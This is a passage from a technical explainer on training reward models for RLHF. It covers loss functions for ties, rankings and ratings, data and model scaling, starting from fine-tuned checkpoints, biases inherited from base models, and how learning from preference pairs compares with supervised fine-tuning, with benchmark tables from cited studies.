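$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

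This is smallest when the scores are equal, so a tie between A and B would pull their scores of 1.2 and 0.7 together. Choosing the winner at random has the same effect on average. Aouad and colleagues chose at random on the rare occasions when two responses had exactly the same reward.

A fuller model treats a tie as a third outcome. It adds a threshold $t \ge 0$ that a response has to clear in order to win:

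$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - t), \qquad P(2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1 - t)$$

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, A would beat B 50% of the time, lose 27% of the time and tie 23% of the time. When $t$ is zero, ties have zero probability and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The terms for a win have the same form as the margin loss, except that $t$ is the same for every pair, while Meta's margin depended on the label.

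Keeping ties makes most sense when the two responses really are equally good. If labellers mostly mark ties because they didn't try to find a difference, training the reward model to score both responses equally is worse than leaving the pair out.

### Whole rankings

Splitting a ranking into pairs isn't the only way to use it. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

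$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For two responses it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

With the sky scores, the model gives A a 46.7% chance of being picked first, B a 53.1% chance among the remaining three, and C a 62.2% chance against D. Multiplying these gives 15.4% for the full ranking, compared with 4.2% if all the scores were equal. The product of the six pair probabilities is lower, at 11.7%, because treating the pairs as independent gives some probability to results that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

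According to Lambert, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind. It represents rankings more faithfully than a set of pairs does, but it is not the standard. Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM on pairs, citing earlier work in which pairwise training did better than training on rankings. Separate pairs cannot be turned into a ranking, so datasets are also easier to combine when any rankings are split into pairs.

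### Regression on ratings

If annotators rated each response separately, a reward model can learn to predict the ratings directly. The usual loss is the squared error between the output and the rating $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \big(r_\theta(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

Training a reward model on ratings of individual responses doesn't require pairs. The scores have a fixed zero point, so they can be low for every response to a prompt. But the model also learns any inconsistencies in how annotators use the rating scale.

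Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, not both, which makes it hard to compare the two approaches fairly. HelpSteer2-Preference has both for the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues used it to train versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the benchmark's four categories, and the overall figure is the average of all four.

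| Training method | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

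Regression on helpfulness and scaled Bradley-Terry differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 3,000 test items. The 1.2-point gap between the standard and scaled losses is more convincing, but it comes from one dataset and one benchmark, and the standard loss did best on reasoning. Adding the margin brought no overall improvement.

Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave the best result. Part of the gain may come from the extra information, since that model learned from two sets of annotations and the others from one. Starting from the regression model also raised the score with the standard loss to 92.7 and with the margin loss to 93.0, so most of the differences between the loss functions became smaller. For HelpSteer3-Preference the following year, Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss for their conventional reward models.

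The choice of loss function seems to matter less than the data. The same team cites earlier tests on RewardBench's hard chat category, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2 but did not exceed 60% after training on HH-RLHF or two other datasets.

### More pairs or a larger model

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured this for seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. At that rate, gaining another five points from data alone would take about 23 times as much data, or roughly 1.5 million comparisons. Disagreement between annotators would also limit the gain. The 6.7-billion-parameter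 model trained on all the data was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness comparisons. With $A$ for the accuracy in per cent, $D$ for the number of comparisons and $P$ for the number of parameters, it amounts to

$$A \approx 72 + 1.5 \log \frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7 \log \frac{P}{100 \text{ billion}}$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point, close to the earlier result, but doubling the model size adds only 0.5. A team with money to spend would then gain more from doubling its data than from doubling its model size, the opposite of what the summarisation project suggests. When Anthropic trained its models on the summarisation comparisons, performance seemed to jump between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters instead of rising smoothly, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model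 had written the summaries. The benefit of a larger reward model thus depends on the task, and it may also depend on which models wrote the responses.

Huang and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that larger reward models were more accurate on the summarisation data, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their held-out set was demanding because its pairs came from 241 combinations of sources, compared with 47 for the training pairs.

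WorldPM extended the measurements to 15 million pairs and 72 billion parameters. That was too many pairs for annotators to label, so the team used questions and answers from StackExchange. For each question, they picked two answers at random and marked the one with more net votes as chosen. They then tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

- On adversarial tests, where the rejected response is well written but wrong or off-topic, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
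- On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two test sets and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model did not improve on any.
- On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size.

The last result is compatible with the steady gains of 2020 because the two studies measured different things. Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on more labels from the same project, and WorldPM's accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs also kept improving. More pairs made WorldPM better at predicting the votes of StackExchange users, but not the preferences of other annotators. The team suspects a conflict over style, since length had less effect on the model's scores as training went on, while some of the test labels favoured longer responses. After correcting for style, the team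 found that the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no benefit, which the team leaves as an open question.

The source of the pairs affected the score more than doubling their number a few times would. With 800,000 pairs from each website, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0 after Reddit and 69.0 after Quora.

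Aouad and colleagues measured how good a response a reward model can find, rather than how many pairs it orders correctly. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, so they knew the true reward of every response. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs labelled by the large model. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true reward it achieved grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training pairs.

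The derivation uses a simple model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. On average, the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so the gain from the data cannot be much more than $s\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point may not exceed $K$, the gain is also at most $s\sqrt{2K}$.

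On this account, the returns from extra data diminish very quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and statistical tests did not clearly favour either. For the two larger models, the tests favoured the square root when the labels were free of noise. Adding realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, made the fit slightly worse, but the overall trend remained.

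The experiment supports the general shape of the curve better than the exact formula. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, but a real reward model is useful because it generalises to them. The experiment also used labels from another model, and the team selected among finished responses instead of training a policy. Still, in all these studies, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. The comparison of websites suggests that a team should check the quality of its pairs before paying for twice as many.

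## Starting the reward model from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint

A reward model that started from random weights would have to learn both English and people's preferences from the preference pairs, so developers start from an existing language model, usually the SFT checkpoint. In most experiments, a fine-tuned model has been a better starting point than a base model, although OpenAI saw little difference when it built InstructGPT.

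### Copied weights and a new output

Nearly all of the reward model's initial weights are copied from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the linear unit that replaces the output layer has about 4,100 weights, compared with more than 7 billion copied ones.

Huang and colleagues draw the new weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For $d = 4{,}096$, the standard deviation is about 1/64. If the numbers in the hidden state are around 1 in size, their weighted sum, the score, is typically within a point or two of zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the first scores would be around 64 in size, and training would begin with very confident, arbitrary predictions.

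Before training, the scores are meaningless, and D (the sky reflects the sea) may well score higher than A (the air bounces the blue around). But the hidden states for A and D already differ in ways that reflect what the SFT model has learned about air, seawater and talking to children. During training, the reward model has to learn which of these differences affect the labellers' preferences.

### The reasons developers give

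Meta started the *Llama 2* reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would share the knowledge acquired in pretraining. A reward model that had never learned why the sky is blue could score D only on its style, and might score it highly because it is pleasantly written.

The other common reason is that the SFT model has already learned to treat a prompt as a request, and its responses resemble those the reward model will score. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), which traces this idea to Ziegler and colleagues, describes a test of it in a video game. The researchers started with an agent trained by imitation, much like an SFT model. They built some reward models on the agent's internal representations and others on random projections, which compress the game's observations using fixed random weights. The reward models built on the agent's representations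 predicted held-out preferences better at every dataset size. This shows that learned representations help, but random projections contain nothing learned, so the test doesn't show whether the agent's own representations are better than another trained model's.

According to *GRAM* (2025), neither pretraining nor ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how prompts and responses correspond. SFT shows it a single correct response to each prompt. *GRAM* therefore first trains the model to write two different responses to the same prompt, without preference labels, and then trains it on preferences.

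*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes a larger departure. Its reward model first learns, also without preference labels, to tell the outputs of different policies apart. It then trains on human rankings, with a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y_r)\big)$$

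This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the score now measures how close a response is to the reference. The developers call this last stage "supervised fine-tuning", although it trains on rankings rather than demonstrations.

### InstructGPT's main text and its appendix

The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) states in its main text that the reward model started from the SFT model with its last layer removed, but Appendix C gives a different starting point. According to the appendix, the team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, and it started from a GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, such as BoolQ (yes/no questions) and RACE (reading comprehension). This fine-tuning was also supervised, but it did not use the contractors' demonstrations.

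The team used this checkpoint mostly for historical reasons. They found similar results when they started the reward model from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model. They give no figures, so the results could still differ by a point or two.

For reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT team started the policies from GPT-3 models fine-tuned for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The SFT models in the evaluations had 16 passes. The reward model and the policy therefore did not share a fine-tuned checkpoint, even when they were the same size, and InstructGPT still worked. If a base model is as good a starting point for the reward model, a team still needs SFT to get responses worth comparing and a policy to train, but not to initialize the reward model.

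Appendix C also reports that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons but trained less stably. This was a particular problem because PPO's value function starts as a copy of the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies. Ouyang and colleagues do not identify the cause of the instability. Other teams have since trained reward models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, so the instability was not a general barrier to large reward models.

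### Reward models from different stages of one family

Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the institute has released the checkpoints from each stage. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from all three checkpoints. They also started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model that Tulu 3 builds on, Meta's own post-trained version of it (Llama Instruct), and two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

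The training data consisted of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and 80,000 from a Skywork collection. The table gives scores on the team's benchmark, where a reward model usually must pick the one correct response out of four. Each row shows the best reward model the team obtained from that starting point.

| Starting checkpoint | Average | Ties | Safety | Factuality | Maths | Staying on topic | Precise instructions |
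|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 64.9 | 54.1 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 83.2 | 36.2 |
| Tulu 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 60.6 | 89.8 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 88.9 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 64.0 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 85.5 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 76.4 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 90.7 | 44.4 |
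| Qwen 7B base | 68.2 | 71.1 | 83.1 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 80.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 81.4 | 44.4 |

Every post-trained Llama checkpoint beat the Llama base model. SFT raised the average by 3.3 points, and the two later Tulu stages together added only 0.5. Llama Instruct scored highest in its family, 7.9 points above the base model. Qwen Instruct beat Qwen base by 5.1 points but did worse on safety.

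More than half of Llama Instruct's lead over the Tulu SFT checkpoint comes from the ties category, which has only 102 prompts and covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Without that category, Llama Instruct would still lead its family, with an average of 72.1 against 69.9 for the next best.

The choice of model family mattered about as much as SFT did. The Qwen base model scored 68.2, the same as Llama 8B after Tulu's SFT. Malik and colleagues also found that a model's strengths seem to carry over to the reward model built on it. Qwen Instruct is good at maths, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model built on it scored 71.6 on maths, compared with 69.9 for one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct.

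Training settings made a larger difference than any of this. With the Tulu SFT checkpoint and only the GPT-4o-labelled pairs, the average ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of epochs. The team ran most of its searches over these settings on the Tulu SFT checkpoint, so that checkpoint had more chances of a good result than the others. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model suits a given policy. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, which a later section covers, reward models started from Llama Instruct worked poorly for training a Tulu policy.

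### Forty starting points and a smaller dataset

Llama 3 models were the default choice for reward modeling in late 2024. That December, half of the top 30 entries on the original RewardBench used one. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. The team used both the preference pairs and the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, and searched for a good learning rate for each model separately.

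They sorted the models into three size groups and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its group. The best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench, depending on the group and the training method. These are relative gains, so a 14% gain on a score of 70 would be about 10 points. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

The team also tested the individual stages of post-training, using the same Tulu checkpoints:

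| Starting checkpoint | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 72.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Tulu 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

SFT improved the overall score by 11.3 points, or 15.5%, mostly through gains in hard chat and safety. The later stages lowered it by 3% to 5%, and the reasoning score ended up slightly below the base model's. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that these stages focus on human preferences and somewhat weaken other abilities. They found the drop in reasoning surprising, because the last stage trains the model on maths, but note that 69% of the benchmark's reasoning items are about code.

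Neither study provides a good reason to start a reward model from a DPO or reinforcement learning checkpoint instead of the SFT checkpoint, although their results seem to disagree at first. Malik and colleagues found that the later checkpoints did better only on the combined data, by half a point. When they trained reward models on each half of the data separately, the SFT checkpoint did best. With only the GPT-4o-labelled pairs, it scored 63.5, against 62.0 after DPO and 62.5 after reinforcement learning. With only the Skywork pairs, the scores were 66.7, 66.0 and 65.2.

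The studies differ more on how much SFT helps. The benchmarks use different scales, so 11.3 points and 3.3 points are not directly comparable, but the amount of data may explain part of the gap. HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 usable pairs, a fiftieth of what Malik and colleagues used. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, a base model may learn much of what SFT would have taught it about requests and answers. That would also fit the InstructGPT team's experience, since their rankings contained at least 200,000 pairs. None of these studies tested this by varying the number of pairs for both a base model and an SFT model.

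### Fine-tuning data or a better model

The Tulu SFT checkpoint has learned from the demonstrations, but it has also learned the format of a conversation, which may account for some of its gain over the base model. It had another advantage in Malik and colleagues' experiment because some of the preference pairs contained its own responses.

Llama Instruct and the Tulu checkpoints share a pretrained model, so the difference between them must come from post-training. Meta's demonstrations might make a better starting point for a reward model, or Llama Instruct might be a more capable model. Comparisons between Qwen and Llama are harder to interpret because the pretraining data differ too. The gain of up to 14% comes from comparing chat models that had all been through some post-training, so it supports choosing the starting model carefully but isn't evidence that SFT helps.

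To separate these explanations, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one base model on different sets of demonstrations, then train a reward model from each resulting checkpoint on the same preference pairs, which neither team did.

Some evidence suggests that general ability matters. Across the 40 models, Ahrabian and colleagues found correlations of 0.8 or more between reward-model performance and several ordinary language benchmarks. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. Developers need a way to identify the top few models without running the full search, which took about 4,500 GPU-hours, but no single benchmark did this reliably.

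A formula combining two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, an instruction-following benchmark and the number of parameters identified 18% more of the top models on average. The team fitted it to the same 40 models, so it may do worse on new ones. Adding estimates of each model's pretraining data cut the formula's average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that pretraining data matter too, though the estimates are indirect and cover only some of the model families.

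### Inherited preferences

A reward model can also inherit biases from its starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen and Tulu did the same for their own families' responses. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data.

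During reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one policy, so a reward model that gave the same bonus to every response from that policy's model family would not change their ranking. This bias matters more when a team uses the reward model to choose between responses from different models, for example to select demonstrations.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found differences in values too. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

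The team then used word lists from psychology to compare words about relationships, such as "friends", with words about individual achievement, such as "success". Across 27 positively worded prompts, Gemma-based reward models ranked the relationship words higher than Llama-based ones did, and the achievement words lower, with a medium effect size. Llama's top ten answers still contained more relationship words than achievement words on average (3.7 against 2.3), while Gemma's contained five relationship words and no achievement words. The test also used one-word answers, which are much shorter than the paragraphs a reward model normally scores.

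Starting from a base model would not remove this bias. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. They also trained new reward models from the two families, using the same pairs and settings for both, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and number of pairs.

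## How learning from pairs differs from supervised instruction tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward model training both start from an existing language model and adjust its weights to make labelled examples more probable. Reward model training is also supervised learning in the general sense, because someone supplies the right answer. That answer is which of two finished responses is better, whereas in SFT it is the next token of a demonstration.

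### The two losses on the sky prompt

Suppose that the demonstration for the sky prompt is just "Air scatters sunlight", with one token per word. The SFT loss for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response up to token $t$.

| Token | Probability | Loss | Upward push on the token's raw score |
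|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| scatters | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| sunlight | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.20 |

The losses add up to 2.303. This is the negative logarithm of 0.1, the product of the three probabilities, so the summed loss measures how likely the model is to write exactly this response.

SFT pushes up only the tokens in the demonstration. Every other token loses probability because the total has to stay at 1, and the push down on each one equals the probability it had. Suppose the demonstration follows "Air" with "scatters", while the model gives "spreads" a probability of 0.4 and "absorbs" 0.1. "Spreads" would be nearly as good as "scatters", and "absorbs" would make the explanation false, but SFT pushes "spreads" down four times as hard because the model was more likely to write it.

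For a reward model, one example consists of two whole responses and a label showing which is preferred, such as A (the air bounces the blue around) over D (the sky reflects the sea). The update raises A's score relative to D's. The label doesn't show which words made A better, so the reward model has to learn that from many pairs. The update also doesn't make any model more likely to write A, because the policy stays the same until a later stage of training uses the scores.

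A demonstration contains more information than a comparison. Given the model's predictions, the three tokens above carry 3.3 bits (2.303 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), while a choice between two equally likely winners carries one bit. But much of the information in a demonstration is about wording, while the one bit in a comparison is entirely about which response somebody preferred.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model training |
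|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and one response | A prompt and two responses |
| Target | The next token at every position in the response | Which response won |
| Loss | Negative log-probability of the tokens | Negative log-probability of the label |
| Signal per example | One target per token | One label for both responses |
| Output of the trained model | Text | A score |
| Epochs in the OpenAI projects | 1 for summarisation, 16 for InstructGPT's SFT models | 1 in both |
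| Dependence on the current policy | None | The responses should resemble those the policy will write |

### The case against likelihood

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why making human-written text more likely is not the same as producing good text.

First, the SFT loss penalizes serious and trivial errors equally. In the example, "scatters" has a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.386. The loss would be the same if the other 75% went entirely to "spreads" or entirely to "absorbs". But the model that favors "spreads" would explain the sky's color correctly every time, while the model that favors "absorbs" would get it wrong three times out of four.

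Maximizing likelihood also trains a model to imitate poor demonstrations. If one in ten demonstrations for the sky prompt gave the sea as the cause, the model with the lowest possible loss would do the same in one answer out of ten.

The third problem is that SFT trains the model to continue text from demonstrations, but in use the model continues its own text, including its mistakes. Once it has written "The sky is blue because it reflects", for example, it has had little training in how to recover, because good demonstrations never contain that mistake. Stiennon and colleagues expect this problem to matter most for long responses. Decoding methods that search for high-probability text can help, but they tend to produce repetition.

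A reward model trained on pairs should do better on the first problem. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes few words but ruins the meaning, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when the improvement made the summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher in 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for people.

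Better demonstrations would largely solve the second problem. Stiennon and colleagues had already filtered the Reddit data they used for supervised training, removing more than half of 287,790 posts, mostly by limiting the length and profanity of the summaries. Their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average than the ones they kept, which corresponds to the kept summary being preferred in about 62% of comparisons.

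InstructGPT provides stronger evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the SFT model trained on fewer than 13,000 contractor demonstrations. They attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

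Better demonstrations help less with the first problem. Even when the demonstrations are perfect, real models match them imperfectly, and the loss does not distinguish harmful mismatches from harmless ones. This would not matter if a model matched them exactly, because it would then make no serious errors. Someone also has to decide which demonstrations are good enough to keep, which is a judgement of quality like the ones labellers make when they compare responses.

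### Why InstructGPT's SFT ran for sixteen epochs

During InstructGPT's 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning, people's ratings of the model kept improving while its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward model score because that score predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

They don't explain how a model can get worse at predicting good answers and better at writing them, but the sky example suggests one way. Suppose that after one epoch the model gives "spreads" a probability of 0.4, "scatters" 0.4 and "absorbs" 0.2, and that after many more epochs these become 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. If the held-out demonstration uses "scatters", its loss has risen from 0.916 to 2.303, even though the chance of a false explanation has fallen from 20% to 5%. The held-out loss penalises the model heavily for favouring one good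 wording when the contractor chose another, but a reader wouldn't mind.

This doesn't apply to reward models, whose held-out loss measures how well they predict people's choices, which is what the team wanted.

Sixteen epochs of supervised training is not a general recommendation. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models for one epoch, on roughly ten times as many examples as InstructGPT used. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from SFT models trained for two epochs. Ouyang and colleagues chose the learning rates for those models by the loss on held-out demonstrations and on pretraining text, not by reward score.

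### Feedback-trained and supervised models compared

The best-known result in favour of comparisons comes from the summarisation project. Labellers preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Both feedback-trained models in the evaluation beat the references that their supervised starting points had learned to imitate. Labellers gave a perfect 7 out of 7 to 23% of the references and 20% of the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries, so imitation had brought that model close to the level of its demonstrations. The feedback-trained model of the same size received a perfect score for 45% of its summaries.

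The feedback-trained models did better partly because they learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary people would prefer from the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After the correction, people still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

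The team also had its Reddit models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any training on news.

| 6.7-billion-parameter model | Mean length in characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback-trained, on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |

The feedback-trained model nearly matched a model trained directly on news summaries, though its own summaries were much shorter. They were 48 characters longer than the supervised Reddit model's, which again explains some of its advantage over that model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that another 100 characters would add 0.38 points to the supervised model's quality and 0.87 to the feedback model's. At those rates, the difference in length accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gap.

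The supervised baseline for InstructGPT was stronger. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4 ± 2% of the time. The team had trained that SFT model for 16 epochs and selected it by reward score, so it had already benefited indirectly from the comparisons.

These results show that training an SFT model further with comparisons and reinforcement learning will probably produce a model people like better. They don't show that a comparison is worth more than a demonstration, because neither team spent as much labeller time on extra demonstrations for the supervised model as it spent on comparisons. Reinforcement learning also used extra compute, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. The supervised summarisers were also at a slight disadvantage because the team trained them with less precise arithmetic, though it estimates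 that this had a smaller effect than making a model 20% larger.

### Log-probability as a judge of quality

A more direct test is to use both kinds of model as judges. An SFT model assigns a log-probability to any summary, so one can check whether people prefer the summaries with higher log-probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often different judges agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better, when both were sampled from the same model at the same temperature.

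| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | Log-probability under the 6.7B supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 68.6% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| 6.7B supervised | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B feedback-trained | 60.4% | 62.3% | 47.3% |

On summaries from the feedback-trained model, log-probability did no better than chance. A smaller supervised model gave 48.0%, so size was not the problem. The reward model reached 62.3%, and there was little room for any judge to do better, because labellers agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time on these summaries, with a standard error of almost six points.

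The pattern in the last column makes sense. A weak model garbles some of its summaries, and garbled text is improbable, so log-probability reflects real differences in quality. Once nearly all the summaries are fluent, they differ mostly in wording and content, and the SFT model's probabilities are a poor guide to which content people want.

But the test is somewhat biased against log-probability because of length. Every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a longer summary almost always has a lower total. In comparisons of the feedback-trained model's summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model assigned the shorter one a higher log-probability about 70% of the time, while labellers preferred the longer one in 55.8% of cases. Dividing log-probability by the number of tokens might have raised its agreement with labellers, but Stiennon and colleagues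 report no such figure. An SFT model is also meant to write text rather than rank finished texts, and it can write good summaries while ranking them badly.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

In all the comparisons so far, the feedback-trained model had more data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed that difference by training two copies of a model on the same responses. They trained one copy with SFT on the chosen responses and the other with DPO on the pairs. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so these experiments have no separate reward model.

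In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. In the remaining pairs, even the chosen response came from a weaker model than the ones being trained. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs instead raised the scores to 59.0 and 64.5.

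The first half of the result is expected, since a model that imitates weaker models gets weaker. To explain the second half, Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something better than both. In the pair C over D, for example, C is the accurate answer about Rayleigh scattering that is too technical for a six-year-old. SFT on C teaches the model to give children formulas. The pair can teach it to prefer true explanations to false ones, and it can apply that preference to answers much better than C. But C also contains more jargon than D, so the pair could also teach the model to prefer jargon. The model needs other pairs, such as A over C, to learn which difference matters.

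To isolate the effect, the team used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

| Training | Average headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
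| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

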